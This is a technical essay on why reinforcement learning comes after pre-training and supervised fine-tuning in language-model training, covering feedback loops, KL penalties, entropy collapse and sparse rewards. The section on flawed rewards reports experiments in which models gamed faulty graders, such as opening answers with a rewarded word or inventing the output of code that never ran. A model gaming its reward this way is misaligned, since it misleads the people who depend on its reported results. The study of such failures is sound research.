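# Why reinforcement learning was added to large language models only after pre-training and supervised training were stable

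## The training stages and the claim about their order

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and produces it by picking likely continuations one after another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers train such models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text. In supervised training, it learns to imitate a smaller set of chosen answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes last, it produces its own answers, receives scores for them, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RL is decades older than large language models, and it had already produced world-class players of board games before developers used it on language at any scale. It came last partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of engineering practice and cost, and the usual explanations tend not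 to separate the two.

### One prompt through the stages

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Repeating this step builds a completion, as Nathan Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, and a modern model has billions to trillions of them.

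Pre-training sets those weights. A sentence from the web might begin "In 1969 Neil Armstrong stepped onto the" and continue with "moon". If the model gives "moon" a probability of 0.2, its loss at that point is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at a probability of 0.8, the loss would be about 0.2. The training program makes small changes to the weights that lower the average loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Developers save copies of the weights during training, known as checkpoints. The model at the end of pre-training is called the base model.

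A base model continues the text it is given, which may not produce an answer. OpenAI showed this in 2022 with the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", an example that Linköping University (2024) uses in its teaching on language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, continued with more requests of the same sort, ending with "Explain evolution to a 6 year old." That is a sensible prediction, since such a line on the web may well come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with both imitation and reinforcement, so the comparison does not show which of them produced the difference.

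The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to the moon request, and the model trains to predict that answer token by token, just as it trained to predict the web. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, describes the loss as very similar to that of pre-training. It compares SFT to learning chess from Magnus Carlsen's games, which can make the learner as good as Carlsen but no better. The biggest difference from pre-training is the data. According to Linköping University, pre-training uses billions of words of low-quality text and occupies thousands of processors for several months, while SFT uses some 10,000 to 100,000 ideal dialogues and needs up to a hundred processors for several days.

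In RL, the model, called the policy, produces several answers of its own to the moon request instead of being given one. Each complete answer is called a rollout and receives a numerical score, the reward. The learning is on-policy because the rollouts come from the model in its current state. Learning from answers written by people or by an older copy of the model is off-policy. The two main kinds of RL for language models differ in where the reward comes from.

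In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. If most of them prefer an answer with pictures to one that explains orbital mechanics, the reward model will score that kind of answer higher, and the policy (the language model being trained) will shift towards it. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, gives the early recipe as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then training the reward model, then optimizing the policy against it.

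A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit the difference. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, describe how a model can gain reward while it gets worse in other respects, for instance by drifting away from normal language. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The policy then maximizes

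average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the reference as frozen, and in practice it is usually the model that came out of SFT. So the standard form of RLHF has the order of stages built into it: without an earlier model there is nothing sensible to stay close to. That is a fact about one recipe, though, and other recipes exist. Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, which periodically resets the model during training and leaves the objective alone, and they report higher reward with less drift.

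The other kind is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a check. Typical checks compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run a program against its unit tests. The moon request is a poor fit for RLVR because no simple check can establish whether a six-year-old would follow the explanation. But if the request said "in exactly two sentences" instead of "in a few sentences", a short program could count them. If the policy then produces eight answers and two comply, those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, so the group's average is 0.25.

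GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The two compliant answers score 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it (many versions then divide these differences by the spread of the rewards). The update makes compliant answers more probable and the others less so. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it raises the probability of an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. According to the chapter on policy gradients in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), such methods differ mainly in how they estimate that excess and how they limit each update to keep the optimization numerically stable.

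The same eight answers give a measure of what the model can already do. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate in the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A model can thus be unreliable on a single try and still succeed often enough over several tries for a reward to have something to work on.

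Developers now often run several phases of RL in a row. According to Lambert, GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, started as a base model and then went through SFT, RL for reasoning, RL for agentic tasks (in which the model acts over many steps) and finally general RL.

In game-playing programs, self-play means training on games that a program plays against copies of itself. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores likely continuations of a game and returns better move probabilities than the network alone gives. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, learned from human games before it turned to self-play, while its successor AlphaZero used no human games. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast on rebuilding AlphaGo, the host Dwarkesh Patel said that a simple policy gradient for a language model has to determine which of perhaps 100,000 tokens earned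 the reward, whereas MCTS proposes a better action at every move. "RL" therefore covers procedures that provide quite different amounts of information to the learner, and a difficulty with one does not necessarily affect the others.

### Schrittwieser and the delay

Julian Schrittwieser has worked on both sides of this contrast. At DeepMind he worked on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, and was first author of *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), which presents a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. He is now at Anthropic. The investor Matt Turck interviewed him for *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck* in October 2025, and one chapter, under three minutes long, is titled "Why RL on LLMs took time (stability, feedback loops)". Turck writes in the episode notes that they discussed why it took time to combine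 pre-training with RL, and what "RL from scratch" gets right and wrong.

The host wrote the title. It mentions a delay and two causes but doesn't explain how they are connected, so it is not good evidence of a worked-out theory of Schrittwieser's. Two of Turck's other interviews that month also took up the subject. The one with Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, has a chapter on why RL on language models "finally started working" in 2024, and the one with Jerry Tworek of OpenAI covers why pre-training and RL are both essential.

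Stability, the first of the two causes, means roughly that training improves the model steadily, without sudden collapses, and that repeated runs give similar results. The RLHF Book also lists stability among the reasons RL works now, describing it as much more tractable than before, though still a first-class research problem. That supports the first half of Turck's parenthesis. It also suggests that instability has lessened but not disappeared, while the basic method has stayed much the same.

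### Three meanings of "after"

The claim that RL came after pre-training and SFT can mean three things. It can describe the stages through which a developer takes a single model (the stage order). It can describe the history of the field (the adoption order), in which large-scale pre-training caught on first, RLHF became common around 2022, and reasoning models with heavy RLVR followed from 2024. It can also describe how a team divides its people and computing power over a project (the allocation order), with RL getting little of either until the earlier stages work.

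The order of training stages within a model can differ from the order in which researchers adopted the methods. A laboratory could make RL its main research interest from the first day and still run it last on every model it trains. The RLHF Book points out that the central ideas of RLVR were in circulation before OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made them mainstream. Language-model researchers who tried those ideas earlier generally began from pre-trained models too, but large-scale RLVR still took years to arrive. So even if the stage order is right, it cannot by itself explain the adoption order.

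### The argument in four premises

The case for putting RL last, as practitioners commonly make it, rests on four premises.

1. Supervised targets are fixed, while RL feeds on itself. In pre-training and SFT the correct next token is on file before the run begins. In on-policy RL the current policy produces the data, so that a bad update leads to worse rollouts, and the next update learns from those. Evidence against this premise would be RL runs that start early and go as steadily as supervised ones under comparable conditions.

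2. RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If all eight answers to the moon request have the wrong number of sentences, all eight rewards are 0, none stands above the average, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A model that began with practically no successes and still learned the task from that same reward, with no easier tasks or hints along the way, would count against it.

3. Faults are easier to isolate without the loop. PPO, the algorithm of much early RLHF, involves four models, among them a learned value function that is itself a large language model and changes during training. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, stress how many assumptions RLHF makes about the way its pieces fit together, such as that the reward model captures what people prefer. The premise would lose much of its force if the most damaging faults turned out to appear only when all the pieces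 run together.

4. A team should settle the architecture before it scales RL. The architecture is the design of the network, and a team that changes it after an expensive RL run may have to pay for the run again. What would tell against this is RL gains that carry over cheaply to a new model, or small RL trials that change which architecture the team prefers.

Schrittwieser's own work complicates the contrast between fixed targets and a feedback loop. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) treats RL both by interaction with an environment and from a fixed dataset, so RL does not have to generate its own data. But its algorithm, Reanalyse, uses planning to compute new, improved targets for existing data. The targets can therefore change even when the data is fixed, whereas in pre-training both are fixed.

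The premises also do not all support the same claim about order. RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which is a reason for the order of the stages even if a team has unlimited money. It is not a reason for SFT in particular, since a base model that gets one answer in ten right already meets the condition. The advice to settle the architecture first is about spending, and a team can follow it while running small RL experiments from the start. The need to isolate faults concerns how people work, and would explain slow adoption at least as well as it explains the order of the stages.

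The feedback loop is the hardest reason to classify. It may well explain why the field was slow to add RL, which is the subject of Turck's chapter. It does not explain the stage order on its own, because moving an unstable loop to the end of training does not by itself make it harmless. Running RL last does limit the damage, because if an RL run collapses, the team can go back to the checkpoint from before it and lose only the RL training.

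## Fixed targets in supervised training and the feedback loop in reinforcement learning

Supervised training and RL change a model's weights in much the same way, but they get their training text from different sources. The argument that RL is less stable rests mainly on this difference.

### The two objectives

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Pre-training and SFT both lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of the loss −ln π over a dataset (in pre-training, x is simply the text so far):

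supervised loss = average of −ln π(y | x), over pairs (x, y) in the dataset

RL raises the average reward R:

RL objective = average of R(x, y), over prompts x in the dataset and answers y from the model

Eysenbach and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of objective and point out that the RL objective uses no dataset of answers. In supervised training the weights affect only how probable the given answers are, while in RL they also determine which answers are generated for scoring.

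Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights has the most effect:

supervised step = average of ∇ ln π(y | x), over the dataset

RL step = average of (R − b) × ∇ ln π(y | x), over the model's own answers

Here b is the baseline, such as the group average in GRPO. A single RL step is therefore much like a supervised step on text that the model has just written, with each answer weighted by R − b. The two differ over successive steps because the supervised dataset stays fixed, while the model's answers change after each update.

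RL steps are also noisier, because a batch of rollouts is a small random sample of what the model could have produced. Lambert writes in *RL Implementation & Practice* that RL gradients are orders of magnitude noisier than supervised ones. Supervised training typically stops gaining much from larger batches once they reach thousands of examples, whereas for OpenAI's system that played the video game Dota 2, this point came at millions of game transitions. Larger batches reduce the noise, but they don't address the feedback loop, which is a separate problem.

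### Round the loop

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, and the model gives one kind of faulty answer with probability 0.01. About 80 of the 8,000 answers are then faulty. If the grader mistakenly scores these slightly too high, the update makes them a little more likely. Once the probability reaches 0.02, the next batch contains about 160 faulty answers, all overscored in the same way. The grader is no worse than before, but its mistake now affects twice as much of the training data. By contrast, a fixed SFT dataset of 8,000 answers with 80 faulty ones still has 80 on the second pass.

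PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far the policy moves on each batch. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual setting, which means that an update gains nothing by moving a token's probability more than 10 to 20% away from its value when the model generated the batch. But the updated model generates the next batch, and the limit is then measured from its new probabilities, so clipping has little influence on where the policy ends up.

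The same amplification works for good answers. If the grader gives high scores to a rare but correct method, each pass produces more examples of it, which is how RL improves a model. Whether the loop improves or harms the model depends on which answers the grader scores higher on balance.

### A grader that favours the wrong answer

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one sound and one faulty. The probability of the faulty answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single adjustable number.

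In supervised training where 1% of the labels give a faulty answer, the push on that answer's logit z is 0.01 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The push is zero at p = 0.01. If p drifts up to 0.05, the push becomes −0.04 and lowers p again. The bad labels do lasting harm, since the model goes on giving the faulty answer 1% of the time, but the harm doesn't grow.

Now suppose an RL grader passes the sound answer 80% of the time and the faulty one 90% of the time, so that it favours the faulty answer by 0.1. The push on z is

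0.1 × p(1 − p)

which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. There is no resting point on the way, and p heads for 1. It does so slowly at first. At p = 0.01 the push is about 0.001, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.025. Solving the equation shows that nearly half the training time needed to reach 50% goes on the first doubling, from 1% to 2%. A team could watch such a run for a long while and see nothing much wrong.

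Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding equation for GRPO:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. J is the share of good answers that the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts, which in this example is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. When J is negative, the bad answers take over. When J is positive they die out, however small J is. To check this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks and corrupted the test results by set amounts. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

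This result also shows an advantage of RL. A grader that accepts 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones is wrong nearly half the time, but in the equation it still slowly reduces the share of bad answers to zero. Supervised training on data with 1% bad labels never gets below 1% bad answers. The feedback loop can therefore tolerate random errors better than training on a fixed dataset, but it can do far worse when the errors favour bad answers.

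### The reference model as an anchor

The KL penalty changes the picture because it gives the loop a resting point. The optimum has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to 1:

optimal π(y | x) is proportional to reference π(y | x) × exp(R/β)

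Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. In the two-answer example, the reference model gives the faulty answer a probability of 0.01, and that answer's extra reward of 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the sound answer by exp(0.1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Final probability of the faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
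| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.996 |

Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the common range for β in RLHF. In this example, the grader's error causes a minor flaw in the model's output at 0.1 and takes over the output completely at 0.01. The outcome depends on the ratio of the grader's error to β, so choosing a safe β requires some idea of how wrong the grader may be. Setting β very high doesn't solve the problem, because it suppresses the useful effects of reward along with the harmful ones.

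*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the result is a compromise between them. The paper argues that without the penalty, maximizing reward turns the model into a degenerate distribution that has lost most of its range of outputs.

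The quality of the optimum depends on the reference. If the reference had given the faulty answer a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.01, the optimum at β = 0.05 would give it 0.76 instead of 0.07. A newly initialized network is a far worse reference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it spreads its probability almost evenly over about 10^94 possible 20-token answers. At β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies the weight of a sensible answer by e^20, or about 500 million, so the optimum is still mostly gibberish unless sensible answers make up at least one in 500 million of those strings. Penalizing departures from such a network only encourages randomness. Pre-training makes it useful to stay close to the reference, which is the best argument from the feedback loop for the order of the stages. This argument supports pre-training more than SFT, because a base model can also serve as the reference.

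Ivison (2025), in *"Modern" RL for LMs*, tells students that developers now often remove the explicit penalty completely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) casts some doubt on how much the penalty ever added, citing a finding that explicit penalties gain more of the measured reward at a given distance from the reference model, but no more of the true reward. By contrast, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that runs without the penalty easily collapsed and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this, possibly because of the kind of problem involved. By the formula, a β that small hardly constrains the optimum, so the penalty must have helped by damping sudden changes during training.

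The pre-trained model is still necessary. A reinforcement learning run that starts from it, takes small steps and stops early stays fairly close to it, even without a term in the objective that penalizes moving away.

### Loss of variety

The loop can also narrow a model's output even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and each correct answer exceeds it by 0.1. The push on each answer is its probability times this margin, which is 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The first gets twice the push because the model produces it twice as often. Rad and colleagues find that under GRPO this continues until the correct answer that began as the most likely has all the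 probability. Supervised training on a dataset with the two answers in a ratio of 2 to 1 would have preserved that ratio.

Researchers measure the variety in a model's choices by entropy, the average of −ln π over those choices, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. A rapid fall towards zero is called entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tracked entropy in eleven open models from four families, using three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the way through training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

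According to *The Entropy Mechanism*, entropy falls when the answers a model already favours also beat the baseline, which is usually the case for a competent model on reasoning problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which reward goes to unlikely answers and entropy rises. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, adds a reason why the effect spreads from one context to another. A model's internal representations of different texts tend to be similar, so rewarding a token the model chose in one context tends to make the same token more likely in others.

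Once the model's outputs lose variety, the feedback loop provides little new information for training. *STARE* (2026) describes how the rollouts in a group become similar, which leaves GRPO little to compare and limits the number of useful training steps. According to *STARE*, sampling with more randomness only delays this.

It is less clear that entropy has to collapse for performance to improve. *The Entropy Mechanism* fits a curve in which performance rises as entropy falls and hits a predictable ceiling when entropy runs out. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and saw the same quick rise and plateau in performance when they left entropy alone. They then added a bonus for variety that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before RL. Entropy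 dropped, recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and overtook the first run. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 also prevented the collapse. These results come from one model and one training set, but they suggest that the ceiling comes from a particular way of running the loop and is not inherent to RL.

Falling entropy is an unreliable sign of trouble. In the two-answer example, entropy is about 0.056 whether the faulty answer has probability 0.01 or 0.99. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues more generally that a fall in average entropy may reflect the removal of errors or the loss of good alternatives. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over 75 or more rounds of tool use, treats a sharp fall as a problem only when reward is still below what the agent could reach. In that case, it returns to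 an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for variety.

### Optimizing a flawed reward

The grader in the worked example made the same mistake at the same rate throughout. Real graders are harder to characterize because their error rate depends on the policy's outputs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using long sums with decimals, where a program can always compute the true answer. With an accurate grader, their two models went from about 20% correct to 90%. The researchers then built various faults into the grader and tracked both the reward the model received and the reward an accurate grader would have given.

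Random errors slowed learning without changing the final result much, as Rad and colleagues had predicted. Consistent errors in the model's favour did more damage. One grader accepted any answer within a set margin of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the model had learned to give approximately right answers, and improvement stalled. Another grader passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and went on to do mostly correct arithmetic, though its score levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that nothing executed and inventing the output, and its true score fell almost to zero.

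The difference arose because outputs containing "python" were worse than average from the start, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic. A grader's initial error rate did not predict how much damage it would do. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Using an accurate grader at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step.

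So the feedback loop affects the grader's accuracy as well as the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, cites a grader without access to reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Testing the grader before training would not have revealed this decline.

These are deliberately awkward cases, and ordinary graders may be safer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines weak sets of programming tests and argues that they still separate right from wrong on average, which puts them well within the range where Rad and colleagues predict no takeover. However, the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of 250 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded answers.

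*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the growing tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins and gremlins largely to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training, these mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. Some of the model's outputs then went into data for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

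That last step makes supervised training and reinforcement learning less distinct. An SFT dataset is fixed during a run, but if an earlier model wrote part of it, the targets are not fully independent of the model, and there is still a feedback loop, though a longer and slower one.

### Trouble with fixed data

Pre-training can also be unstable. The loss can jump suddenly, which engineers call a spike, and in a bad run it diverges and never comes back down. This can happen even with fixed data, because the gradient still depends on the current weights. For example, if the loss is ½aw² for a single weight w, a gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w. When ηa is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss grows without limit. Engineers deal with spikes by returning to a checkpoint and then lowering the learning rate or skipping some of the data,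 much as *Long-MDR* does with an RL run.

So calling one method stable and the other unstable overstates the difference. Some RL collapses also have software or numerical causes unrelated to the feedback loop. The more reliable difference is in how failures show up. When a pre-training run diverges, its loss visibly rises, but when RL exploits a flawed grader, the reported reward improves while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about RL runs on one or a few processors, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

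On-policy RL may do less harm than SFT to a model's other abilities. SFT can train a model on an answer it would almost never have given, and the less likely the answer, the more strongly training changes the model to produce it. On-policy RL uses answers that the model already produces, so it seldom has to make such an unlikely answer common. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt of the computing company CoreWeave argues for similar reasons that RL is less likely to make a model forget its earlier abilities. An interview is weak evidence, though experiments have since measured forgetting under both methods. If Corbitt is right, the damage from RL comes mostly from what the grader rewards, not from training on the model's own output.

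Another weakness of fixed data is that the model learns to predict each token from text that someone else wrote, but in use it must continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each token, about 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one, and the training data may hold few examples of how to continue after it. In the blog post *The Paradigm*, jbetker (2025) argues that pre-training data will not always contain the corrections a model needs, because models fail in ways that the people who wrote the data never did. Ivison also lists a closer match between training text and the model's own output as a reason to use RL.

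The data's dependence on the weights is an advantage here. Rollouts contain the model's own mistakes, and those that recover receive higher rewards than those that do not. As the model improves and its mistakes change, the training data changes too, unlike a fixed dataset. But the model can learn to recover this way only if some rollouts with mistakes still end in a correct answer.

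## Why reward teaches little until the model sometimes succeeds

An untrained language model fails at almost every task, so nearly all its rollouts score 0 and a policy gradient has little to reinforce. Both the size of this difficulty and the point at which it fades are fairly easy to calculate.

### Bits from a label and bits from a score

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, Patel and the robotics researcher Eric Jang discussed how an untrained model might learn to complete "The sky is" with "blue". Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and gives them all the same probability. In supervised training, the data supplies the word "blue", and the update immediately makes that token more likely. In RL, the model has to guess, and a wrong guess such as "halcyon" scores 0. It needs 100,000 guesses on average to produce "blue" once, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't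 done so after that many.

Patel measures the difference in bits, the unit in which information theory counts how much an observation reduces uncertainty. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, then

information from a correct label = −log₂ p

information from a right-or-wrong score ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The second expression is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 1/100,000, the label provides about 16.6 bits and the score at most 0.00018, a ratio of roughly 92,000 to 1. The score provides so little because it is nearly always 0, as expected, and a 0 for "halcyon" rules out only one of 100,000 candidates. At p = 0.5, the label and the score each provide one bit. But a model that starts from random guessing must first raise its success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, then to one in 1,000, and so on, and the scores provide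 almost no information for most of that improvement.

Long answers add a separate problem, because a whole rollout gets only one score. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord puts an upper limit of about 16 bits on what a model can learn from one token of pre-training, or about 11 bits once it knows how common each token is. A trained model learns far less than 11 bits from a typical token, since it already predicts most tokens fairly well. A 10,000-token rollout with a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

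The formulas make the comparison look more exact than it is. If a question has only two possible answers, a score of 0 for one shows that the other is correct, so a score gives exactly as much information as a label. Yet at p = 0.9 the formulas give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the score. They are most reliable when p is tiny and there are many possible answers, which is the case that matters here.

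A more serious gap is that bits measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, notes that RL often improves a language model markedly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which pre-training never does. It suggests that most of the bits in pre-training go towards predicting tokens irrelevant to a particular task, while the single bit from a score indicates whether the model succeeded at that task. The essay adds that supervised training on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than a policy gradient, even though it provides a signal at every token. It presents all this as speculation and reports no measurements. It also accepts that RL can change a model only slightly because it provides so few bits. On this account, RL can improve a strong base model very efficiently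 but could not teach a model language from scratch.

### Groups with no gradient

With GRPO, engineers can count the groups that produce no gradient because all their rewards agree. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), the chance of this for G rollouts is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success at all. The table sets this beside the figures for bits.

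| Success rate | Bits from a label | Most bits from a score | Groups of eight with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a success rate below which most groups have no gradient, about 8% for groups of eight. At the worst point of one training run in that study, 85% of groups had no gradient and the policy practically stopped changing. *DRIFT* (2026) applies full-strength GRPO only to problems with success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups provide a signal. Problems that are too easy also provide too little signal, so a training set can become less useful as the model improves.

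The few usable groups from a weak model also give a noisy training signal. At a success rate of 1%, about 96% of the groups that contain any success contain exactly one. The update then depends on a single rollout, including any irrelevant habits in it. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives this effect formally and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes in the group.

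Engineers have several ways to waste less computation on groups without a gradient. Dynamic sampling generates extra groups and discards those whose rewards are all the same, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the discarded groups still have to be generated. At a 1% success rate, that means about 104 rollouts for every usable group of eight. The paper's method predicts each prompt's difficulty beforehand and skips the unpromising ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) extracts a learning signal from the entropy of individual tokens when all the rewards agree. This keeps training going, though entropy alone cannot show which answer is right. Selecting prompts helps only if the model succeeds on some of them, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes that no selection method can create a gradient at p = 0.

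*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between a checkpoint's performance and the share of problems on which all its rollouts fail. This is weak support for the argument, because a worse model will fail completely on more problems whether or not the missing gradients hold it back.

The success rate p is never exactly zero, because a language model gives every token some probability, so any answer would turn up eventually. At a success rate of 1%, a model needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. At one in 100,000 it needs about 69,000, and an untrained network's success rate is far lower still for answers longer than a few tokens. A model that "cannot" learn from reward is therefore one that would need too many rollouts to reach its first success.

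### Long tasks and OpenAI's Universe

Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9 and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. About 96% of groups of eight rollouts will then contain no success. Raising the reliability of each step to 0.95 increases the task's success rate to 7.7% and reduces the share of groups without a success to 53%. A modest improvement in individual steps, which more pre-training can provide, therefore produces about 15 times as many successful rollouts. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they can often notice and correct mistakes, but an untrained agent lacks that ability.

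In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel about an attempt to do without pre-training. As part of a project called Universe, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too sparse for it to learn from. If a task takes three correct clicks, each on a button that fills 0.3% of the screen, random clicking completes it about once in 37 million attempts, even when no typing is required.

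Karpathy now considers the project "way too early". Current agents that use computers are built on language models, and Karpathy concludes that "you have to get the language model first". This is one participant's recollection, and it combines two explanations. One is that rewards were sparse. The other is that the networks of the time lacked useful internal representations of text and screens, in which case they might have learned slowly even from frequent rewards. Pre-training addresses both problems, so the later success of agents built on language models does not show how much each one mattered.

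### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how far a clever algorithm can make up for a poor starting model. They count two costs separately, the number of answers the learner generates and the number it submits for scoring. Their measure of the starting model is its coverage coefficient:

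coverage coefficient = largest value of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and answers y

Here π_ref is the starting model and π\* is the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. If π\* gives a correct proof a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.001, the ratio for that proof is 500. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers you would have to sample from the starting model to get a good one, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

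The theorem concerns algorithms that have to work on every problem of a certain type. Any such algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text, or generate a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient. The proof uses a single prompt with one good answer among a great many poor ones. A learner can keep sampling from the starting model until that answer turns up. Otherwise it can adjust the model without knowing which changes make the answer more likely, but the number of adjustments to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty limits how long the search can take, because it keeps the probability π\* gives each answer within a factor of e^(1/β) of the starting model's. A strong penalty shortens the search only by ruling out targets that differ more from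 the starting model.

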